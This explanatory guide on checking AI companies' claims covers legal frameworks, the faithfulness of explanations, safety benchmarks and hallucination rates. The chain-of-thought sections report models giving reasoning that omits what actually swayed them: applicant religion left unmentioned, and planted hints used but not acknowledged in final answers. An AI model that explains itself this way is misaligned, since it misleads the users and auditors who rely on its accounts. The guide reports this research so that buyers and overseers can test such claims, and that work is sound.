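In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, but have to show compliance in other ways where they have not signed. Companies that sign the safety chapter send regulators a framework and a report on each covered model, while the public may see only summaries. The version of a safety claim that carries the most legal risk in Europe may therefore be one that buyers and journalists cannot read.

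### Whether liability makes companies promise less

SB 53's good-faith exemption does not cover the duty to follow a published framework. Suppose one developer promises to give outside testers at least 30 days with every model, and another promises to "involve external experts where appropriate". If both allow 20 days, the first has broken its framework and could be fined, even if it made the promise sincerely, while the second has probably complied. The law requires frameworks to describe how a company uses outside assessors but sets no minimum amount of testing, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the second wording.

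Liability can also discourage companies from discussing danger. In November 2026 four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites company leaders' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that they know their systems are unsafe, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. But silence is also risky, since the eight states accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known dangers. The law therefore discourages precise promises more consistently than it discourages frank warnings.

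Company policies offer only limited evidence of this. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. This lets it set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without necessarily making them legal duties, although a false statement about either document could still break the law. Anthropic may have separated the two to limit its liability, but the separation could also preserve commitments it would otherwise have deleted.

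Other vague or conditional wording is older than the law. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition is a more obvious explanation for that clause than the law, and may also explain why several companies weakened their pledges to pause development.

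Defenders of legal duties can reply that these duties make vague promises easier to recognise. SB 53 requires large developers to address the same ten subjects, so readers can compare their answers. When a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also describe and justify any redactions, as far as it safely can. An outsider trying to write indicators will quickly notice a promise that can't be checked with a yes-or-no question.

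This is a good reason to keep the duties, but it is strongest while some companies still make precise statements. If every developer adopts the same cautious phrases, comparing their statements reveals much less. The law also does not say how good a justification has to be. Minimum requirements, such as a set period of outside testing, would address the problem more directly.

### Finding the most exposed version of a claim

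1. Copy the claim, its date and the product it describes.
2. Look for the same subject in the company's SB 53 framework, the model card for the current model, and any registration statement or annual report. For Anthropic's protection of model weights, this means starting with the Frontier Compliance Framework and not the page on voluntary commitments.
3. Compare the verbs and conditions. If a website says "we test every model" and the framework says "we aim to test models where appropriate", rely on the framework.
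4. Check that the law covers the company and the subject, and find out who could enforce it. A claim about fairness may have no protection under SB 53 but still fall under consumer-protection law.
5. Read the previous version of the document and the company's justification for any change.
6. If the claim appears only in marketing, ask the company to put it in a contract, with a remedy if it proves false. A large customer can often obtain this, and a refusal to repeat an advertised claim in a contract is a reason to trust it less.

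## Testing the explanations offered to users and buyers

A contract or a law can make a company pay for a false claim, but somebody first has to show that the claim is false. If a lender tells an applicant "we refused your loan because of your existing debts", somebody has to test the model to show that this explanation is false.

### How companies produce explanations

Many products list the factors that most influenced an output. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods for producing such lists. LIME takes one case, such as a loan application, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results and reports the factors with the largest weights.

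SHAP assigns each factor its average effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose a lender's model gives an average applicant a score of 50. Adding one woman's income alone raises the score to 60, adding her debts alone lowers it to 30, and adding both also lowers it to 30. Her income raises the score by 10 points if added first and has no effect if added second, so SHAP assigns it 5. Her debts lower the score by 20 points if added first and by 30 if added second, so SHAP assigns them −25. The two figures add up to −20, the difference between her score and the average applicant's.

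For images, a similar method highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the model's output. The Wilson Center's *Developing Trust in Black Box AI* gives the example of a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. If the highlights fall on the background instead of the animal, the developer has found a fault before release.

A company can also train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, and show people the surrogate's rules. A lender's surrogate might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income or who has missed two payments in the past year.

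Social networks and online shops attach "why am I seeing this" notices to advertisements and recommendations. Software typically fills in a template from the data the company holds, for instance "because you visited a gardening website". Such a notice can be true and still leave out most of the reason. For example, an advertiser may have asked to reach everyone over 30 in a city, while the platform's model chose this user out of a million.

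Language models write their explanations in ordinary sentences. Many now write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show users all of it or a summary. Others explain an answer only when a user asks. The answer can depend on reasoning written before it, so that reasoning is not strictly post-hoc, but it can be just as misleading as a post-hoc explanation.

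### Persuasive, faithful and useful

An explanation is persuasive if people find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the underlying model's reasoning. An explanation is useful if it helps someone make a better decision or contest a bad one.

A lender might tell a rejected applicant, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." Most people would find that explanation convincing, but it is faithful only if income actually led to the refusal. It is useful if the applicant can then correct a wrong figure or ask for a smaller loan. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a printout of all the weights in the lender's model would be perfectly faithful but useless to applicants.

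Developers gain a reputation for explainability mainly by giving persuasive explanations, because customers can tell immediately whether an explanation sounds reasonable. They rarely have the means to test whether it is faithful, and its usefulness may take months to show. A product that cannot give convincing reasons for its output can also fail commercially. The Wilson Center cites research attributing the failure of IBM's Watson for Oncology largely to the fact that it could not explain its recommendations to doctors when they differed from the doctors' own, though inaccurate training may also have contributed.

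### How much trust an empty explanation earns

In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. When her reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got informative explanations, for example that the app used age, weight and height to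 calculate a minimum calorie intake.

| Result | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people who got empty explanations also agreed that the explanations made the algorithm's workings easier to understand. Trust was somewhat firmer among those who got real explanations, six of whom agreed strongly, compared with three of those who got empty ones. The groups were very small and all the participants had a background in IT, so the experiment suggests an effect but does not measure its size. The researchers recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

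Empty explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had little connection to the AI's prediction, and fewer of them followed the AI. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People may be harder to fool about pop songs than about calorie calculations because they have their own opinions about songs.

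Honest explanations can also reduce trust in a company. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-recognition experiment in which participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. If a good model relies on patterns that people find strange, its developer has a commercial reason to show users a more familiar explanation.

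Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This is weak by the scale in their text, although they call it moderate in the abstract. Differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Results also differed considerably between studies, and most of this research predates today's chatbots. Explanations probably won't transform a company's reputation. The correlation also doesn't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust.

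### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 320 people. Each participant made 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

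The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds, it would explain why relying more on a fairly good AI did not produce better decisions.

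An earlier experiment involving some of the same researchers, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), had a similar result with an older type of explanation. The AI's predictions improved people's decisions, but adding explanations had no significant further effect.

Reviews of this research can seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which people performed better overall with help from explainable AI, and the improvement was larger with text than with tables of data. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations often brought no benefit beyond the AI's prediction alone. Both findings can be right, since a good prediction helps with or without an explanation. A vendor who reports that staff did better with "our explainable AI" should therefore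 say whether the comparison group had the same AI without the explanations.

The type of explanation may matter too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports contrasting results across studies. In one, seeing similar examples made people more accurate when the AI was right, while lists of factors tended to make them rely on it too much when it was wrong. In a stock-trading study, however, people given examples relied too much on the AI when it was confident but wrong. A format that worked in one task may not work in another, so buyers should run a trial with their own staff and include cases the AI gets wrong.

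### Fidelity and what an average hides

Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation's simplified account of a model, called a surrogate, predicts the same output as the model itself. Suppose a lender tests its surrogate on 1,000 past applicants and it matches the model for 950 of them. The lender advertises explanations that are "95% faithful", but all 50 mismatches are in one group of 100 applicants, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories.

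| Applicants | Number | Surrogate and model agree | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group of 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

For the smaller group, the surrogate agrees with the model no more often than a coin toss would. If the model refuses someone the surrogate would have approved, the surrogate's rules can't give the true reason because they don't lead to a refusal, so the people who most need an explanation may get a false one.

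Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in real data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested four explanation methods on two types of model. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. These gaps are much smaller than those in the invented case, but they are large enough to matter to a lender with a million customers. Retraining the explanations with more weight on the groups with lower fidelity narrowed some gaps but did not close them. A buyer should therefore ask for the fidelity for each group and the number of people in it.

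High fidelity doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the same inputs as the model. If people in certain postcodes nearly always have low incomes, a surrogate that uses only income could match a model that uses only postcodes. The applicant would be told that the decision was based on income, and a regulator would miss the use of postcodes.

Companies can use explanations that make a model look fairer than it is, which researchers call "fairwashing". Anyone checking for discrimination should examine the model's decisions rather than rely on its explanations.

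### Randomising the model and altering the factor

One check on faithfulness is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. This erases what the model learned, so the explanations should change a great deal. If they stay nearly the same, they can't depend on that learning. For instance, a heat map might just trace the outline of the object in a photograph, which people would find convincing because they would look there too.

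This check suits heat maps and lists of factors. It makes little sense for a chatbot's written reasoning, since a randomised language model produces gibberish. The check also requires access to the weights, so most buyers will have to ask the vendor for the results. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it badly.

The other check is to change the factor the explanation names and see whether the output changes. This requires no access to the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version for language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names of the inputs,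 "max" and "min", had caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in one of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

That is strong evidence that the names mattered. A full investigation of this kind cost only about $1–2. Karvonen and colleagues also gave another AI model three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict what such edits would do. For now, changing the input and running the model again is more dependable than using these tools.

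Repeating a test matters because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that many tests of faithfulness ignore this variation, and that asking a model to explain itself can also change how well it performs the task.

Suppose a buyer takes 100 refusals that a lending system attributes to high debts. The buyer lowers the debts below the stated limit, changing nothing else, and 80 refusals become approvals. When the buyer resubmits the original applications unchanged, four become approvals. The explanation therefore seems right in most cases. The buyer then changes only the applicants' first names, which the system never mentioned, and five become approvals. That is too close to four to suggest that names matter. If 25 had become approvals, the buyer would have found an important factor that the explanations left out.

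The explanations given to the 20 applicants whom the system still refused were not necessarily false. Some of these applicants may have had two problems, each serious enough for a refusal on its own, so fixing one did not change the decision. To check this, the tester can lower the debts and correct the other problem together, then correct only the other problem. Edits should also produce realistic applications, since a model may give odd results for an applicant with no income and a large mortgage.

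A rejected borrower usually can't run these tests because they have only one application to submit. A business customer can run them during a trial period, and a regulator may be able to require them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A chatbot's reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer, even though it looks more informative than a list of factors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on ordinary questions, without planting anything to mislead them. Models systematically preferred certain answers depending on how a question was worded, and their reasoning often justified the preferred answer without mentioning the preference.

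*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

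Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where its decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a factor. A bank that checked only the written reasoning would have found a sensible argument about debt in both the approved and the rejected file. Most effects in the study were about this size or smaller, and the gender and race effects generally favoured women and minority applicants. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, fair or unfair.

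Models differ in how much they mention. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of its initial responses, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's likely background and called it irrelevant. An auditor can investigate such statements, but they do not prove that the model ignored the applicant's background.

Other researchers plant a hint in the question so that they know what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said that it came from a stolen answer key. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's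 Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged the claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Larger models were not clearly more likely than smaller ones to acknowledge hints.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. The figures above come from a single AI judge. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A vendor could honestly quote either number, so a claim that a model's reasoning is "99% faithful" means little unless the vendor also discloses the scoring method.

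Users may also see much less than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, searched separately for hint-related words in the models' reasoning and in their final answers.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
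| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 final answers. Keyword searches are crude, and because the instruction was only to select one answer, some models may have left out the hint to be brief. Even so, anyone who reads only the final answer would miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases. Business buyers need to know whether the product keeps the full reasoning and lets an auditor read it.

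Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. The rates may have risen or fallen, so a buyer should repeat the tests on the version it plans to use.

### The case for imperfect explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on written explanations has concentrated too much on failures, and that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other AI models then tried to predict the original models' answers to 7,000 slightly different questions, with and without the explanations.

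Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without explanations and 79% accurate with them, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from the best models had a real benefit, correcting about a third of the mistaken predictions.

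But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read them wrongly predicted the next answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Much of the benefit also comes simply from the explanations being sensible. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, for instance replacing a GPT-5 model's explanation with a Claude 4.5 model's. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from around 30–36% to 28–33%. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. They may be right, but roughly nine-tenths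 of the improvement did not require self-knowledge. Using a different test, Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. A model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself could.

Another defence of these explanations doesn't require them to be very faithful. Someone who gets a specific reason can check and dispute it. If a lender cites a missed payment, the applicant can produce a bank statement showing that the payment arrived. If the lender then changes its decision, the explanation has served its purpose, even if it described the model crudely. If the lender corrects the record and the model still rejects the application, the applicant has evidence that the stated reason was incomplete. A person who hears only that "the algorithm takes many factors into account" has nothing to dispute. This fits the UK survey, in which most people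 said that a right to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI.

The argument is persuasive for decisions that rest on facts people can correct, but a false reason can do harm. An applicant might spend a year paying off debts that never affected the decision. An explanation also doesn't help people contest a decision unless someone has the power to reverse it. The benefit is plausible but largely untested, because the experiments described here measured trust, accuracy and prediction, not whether people won appeals.

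A company that offers this defence should be able to support it with its own records. A buyer or regulator can ask how many people contested a decision in the past year, how many of those decisions the company reversed, and whether the stated reasons helped people show the mistakes. Very few reversals could mean that the system is accurate or that the appeals process is a formality. An independent reviewer could help tell which by checking a random sample of the rejected appeals.

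## Checking whether a safety score measures more than capability

Developers often cite a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as evidence that a new model is safer. Unlike composite company grades, which rest largely on documents and experts' judgement, benchmark scores are based on how a model behaved. But a safety score can also rise simply because the new model is more capable.

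TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts will probably score better, even if nobody at the company worked on honesty. A company that advertises that improvement as progress on safety is safetywashing, perhaps without meaning to. Ren and colleagues think companies do this mainly for appearances, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety research when they apply for grants.

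### The method

In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can. For chat models, it captured about 71%.
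3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

One of the researchers writes in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) that a plain average of the 12 scores would probably give similar results. The team also ranked models by the computing power used to train them, which does not depend on the choice of capability tests, and got mostly similar results.

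### A worked example

The scores below are invented. Rank 1 is the highest score, and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its rank on the safety test. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Capability (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | d² | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 (5) | 44 (5) | 0 | 72 (4) | 1 |
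| B | 52 (4) | 51 (4) | 0 | 90 (1) | 9 |
| C | 61 (3) | 63 (2) | 1 | 65 (5) | 4 |
| D | 70 (2) | 60 (3) | 1 | 81 (2) | 0 |
| E | 83 (1) | 78 (1) | 0 | 77 (3) | 4 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 18 |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five models, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120.

- Truthfulness: 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 120 = 0.9
- Jailbreaks resisted: 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ 120 = 0.1

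A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relation. In this table, a model's capability predicts its rank on the truthfulness test almost perfectly, but predicts its resistance to jailbreaks hardly at all.

Suppose the maker of model E releases model F, with a capability score of 88, and announces that truthfulness has risen from 78 to 82. From model A to model E, truthfulness rises by 34 points and capability by 43, or about 0.8 points of truthfulness for each point of capability. Model F's five extra points of capability should therefore add about four points of truthfulness, which accounts for the whole announced increase. If model F instead scored 92 on truthfulness, ten points higher than expected from its capability, the company could reasonably claim that something other than capability had improved.

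Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.9, so chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem. They at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

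### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are their results for chat models, converted from percentages:

| What the benchmark tests | Rank correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
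| Difficult science questions and long documents, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Social bias, three main tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
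| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy, or repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The study covered about two dozen safety measures for language models, and around half correlated highly with capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The measures included science questions from GPQA, which Wang, Han and colleagues use to measure capability, and a test of reading long documents, which few buyers would consider a safety test. Without those two and the two preference tests, the share would be closer to 40%.

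A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores rise with capability. More capable models did better at knowing what is ethical but behaved worse in the text games. Even two measures of the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Calibration error, which measures departures from this, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had one of 0.96.

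A model's Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. A company could replace the second model with the first and report that its Brier score had fallen by 80%, even though calibration had not changed.

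A strongly negative correlation with capability creates the opposite problem, because a weak model can look safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a safety test may rate GPT-5 below GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help to design a weapon. In the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so some of that score may reflect incompetence.

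### What later studies found

These results cover models from 2024 or earlier. Later research supports the general warning more than the exact share. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. The study compared benchmarks with one another instead of with a single capability score, so it is not a strict replication.

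Their clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Some questions come with a text that does not contain the answer, so a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. Others can be answered from the text, so a good score mainly requires careful reading. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 between scores on these easier questions and capability. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias test reported in recent commercial releases, so a company can report that its model is less biased when it mostly reasons better.

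Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. A benchmark that correlates weakly with capability can therefore still be a poor test of safety, as Ren and colleagues had already cautioned. It may measure some narrow behaviour, or very little.

Wang, Han and colleagues studied four safety benchmarks for AI agents, with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

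F1 also has a worse weakness, which is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore real models. Such a program catches every unsafe record, and it is right 52.7% of the time because about 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models scored.

### Objections to the method

A more capable model can be safer even if nobody set out to improve safety. If it makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, a hospital benefits, and a buyer choosing between two models should count that gain. But the gain is not evidence that the company's safety programme achieved anything, and the same growth in capability may add dangerous knowledge. The cause of the gain also matters to funders. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that persist as models improve, because problems that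 shrink need less of their help.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also objects that safety scores could rise with capability without capability causing the improvement. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work. The commenter adds that researchers could lower a correlation by choosing models that had received more safety training. In reply, one of the researchers agrees that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, and recommends comparing models trained in similar ways.

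Developers do much of their safety training after the base stage, yet TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still 0.70 among base models, compared with 0.81 among chat models. Later safety training therefore can't explain most of the correlation. For a new commercial model, the best evidence would be its scores before and after safety training, which usually only the developer can provide.

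The spread of the scores also matters. Suppose five models score 90.1, 90.3, 90.6, 90.8 and 91.0, in order of capability. The correlation with capability is 1, but the most capable model leads by less than a point, so nobody could advertise much of an improvement. A safety technique that raised a model to 97 would stand out. adamk accepts this point, but notes that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. For instance, the test may be too easy. When Wang, Han and colleagues used a single well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not separate those 11.

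### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines to answer 16, its rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%.

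Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, published October's results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and November's in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rates below are for version 1.1 of the test. Effort is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, and the Intelligence Index is the company's overall measure of capability.

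| Model | Effort | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October | 50% | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% | 62 |

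Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are within two points of each other on capability, but Carbon's guessing rate is about a fifth of the others'. The difference therefore probably comes from Google's training or product decisions rather than from capability. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't have to be highly capable to avoid guessing.

The capability index partly overlaps with the hallucination rate, because avoiding hallucination makes up 5% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that part is 100 minus the rate, it gives Argon about 2.3 points more than GPT-6 Astra. The gap in their other abilities would then be slightly wider than the gap in the table.

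A low rate also has a drawback if the model knows less or declines too readily. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. Its rate is therefore roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Argon gives only about two wrong answers per 100, but gets about 48 right. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while a service that gives unchecked advice to the public might be better off with Argon.

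Changes to the test can look like changes in the model. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15% on the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. A chart showing 15% in September and 4% in October would suggest rapid progress on a model Google had only just released.

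### Questions to ask about an announced improvement

- What is the baseline? Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The improvement shrank from 8 percentage points to 7.4, but as a proportion it grew from 66% to 79%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. A reader needs both models' scores, from the same version of the test.
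- How does the model compare with others of equal capability? Ask for the score before and after safety training, or for several rivals with similar capability scores. After adjusting for capability, Wang, Han and colleagues still found large differences between developers in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. A company whose safety work has an effect should be able to show a difference of this kind.
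- Who ran the test, and with what settings? OpenAI's 2% and the 50% from Artificial Analysis come from different tests, so neither disproves the other. Settings matter even within one test. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and a company could advertise the lower rate alongside capability scores from the higher setting.
- What did the company omit? If it reports a single bias test, ask for others, particularly if the test is BBQ accuracy. If a model refuses more harmful requests, ask how many harmless ones it now refuses as well. Ask too which safety scores fell, and whether the company chose its benchmarks before or after it saw the results.

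## What happens when a commitment becomes expensive

A company can publish documents, answer a scorecard's questions and raise a benchmark score without giving up anything it wants. Its promises reveal more about its priorities once keeping them would cost it sales, speed or political favour. An outsider can examine such a moment as follows:

1. Copy the promise with its date, exceptions and footnotes. Companies replace their policies, so keep the old version.
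2. Find the date when keeping the promise would begin to cost something, and estimate how much.
3. Compare what the company did around that date with what it said. It may have kept the promise, broken it, or rewritten it shortly before it applied.
4. Check who made the decision. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models, which could look like a voluntary pause. But as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the company's share sale, explains, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.
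5. Ask whether the company could have foreseen the cost, whether good publicity made up for it, and what a company with a symbolic programme would have done. If it would have done the same, the episode is weak evidence.
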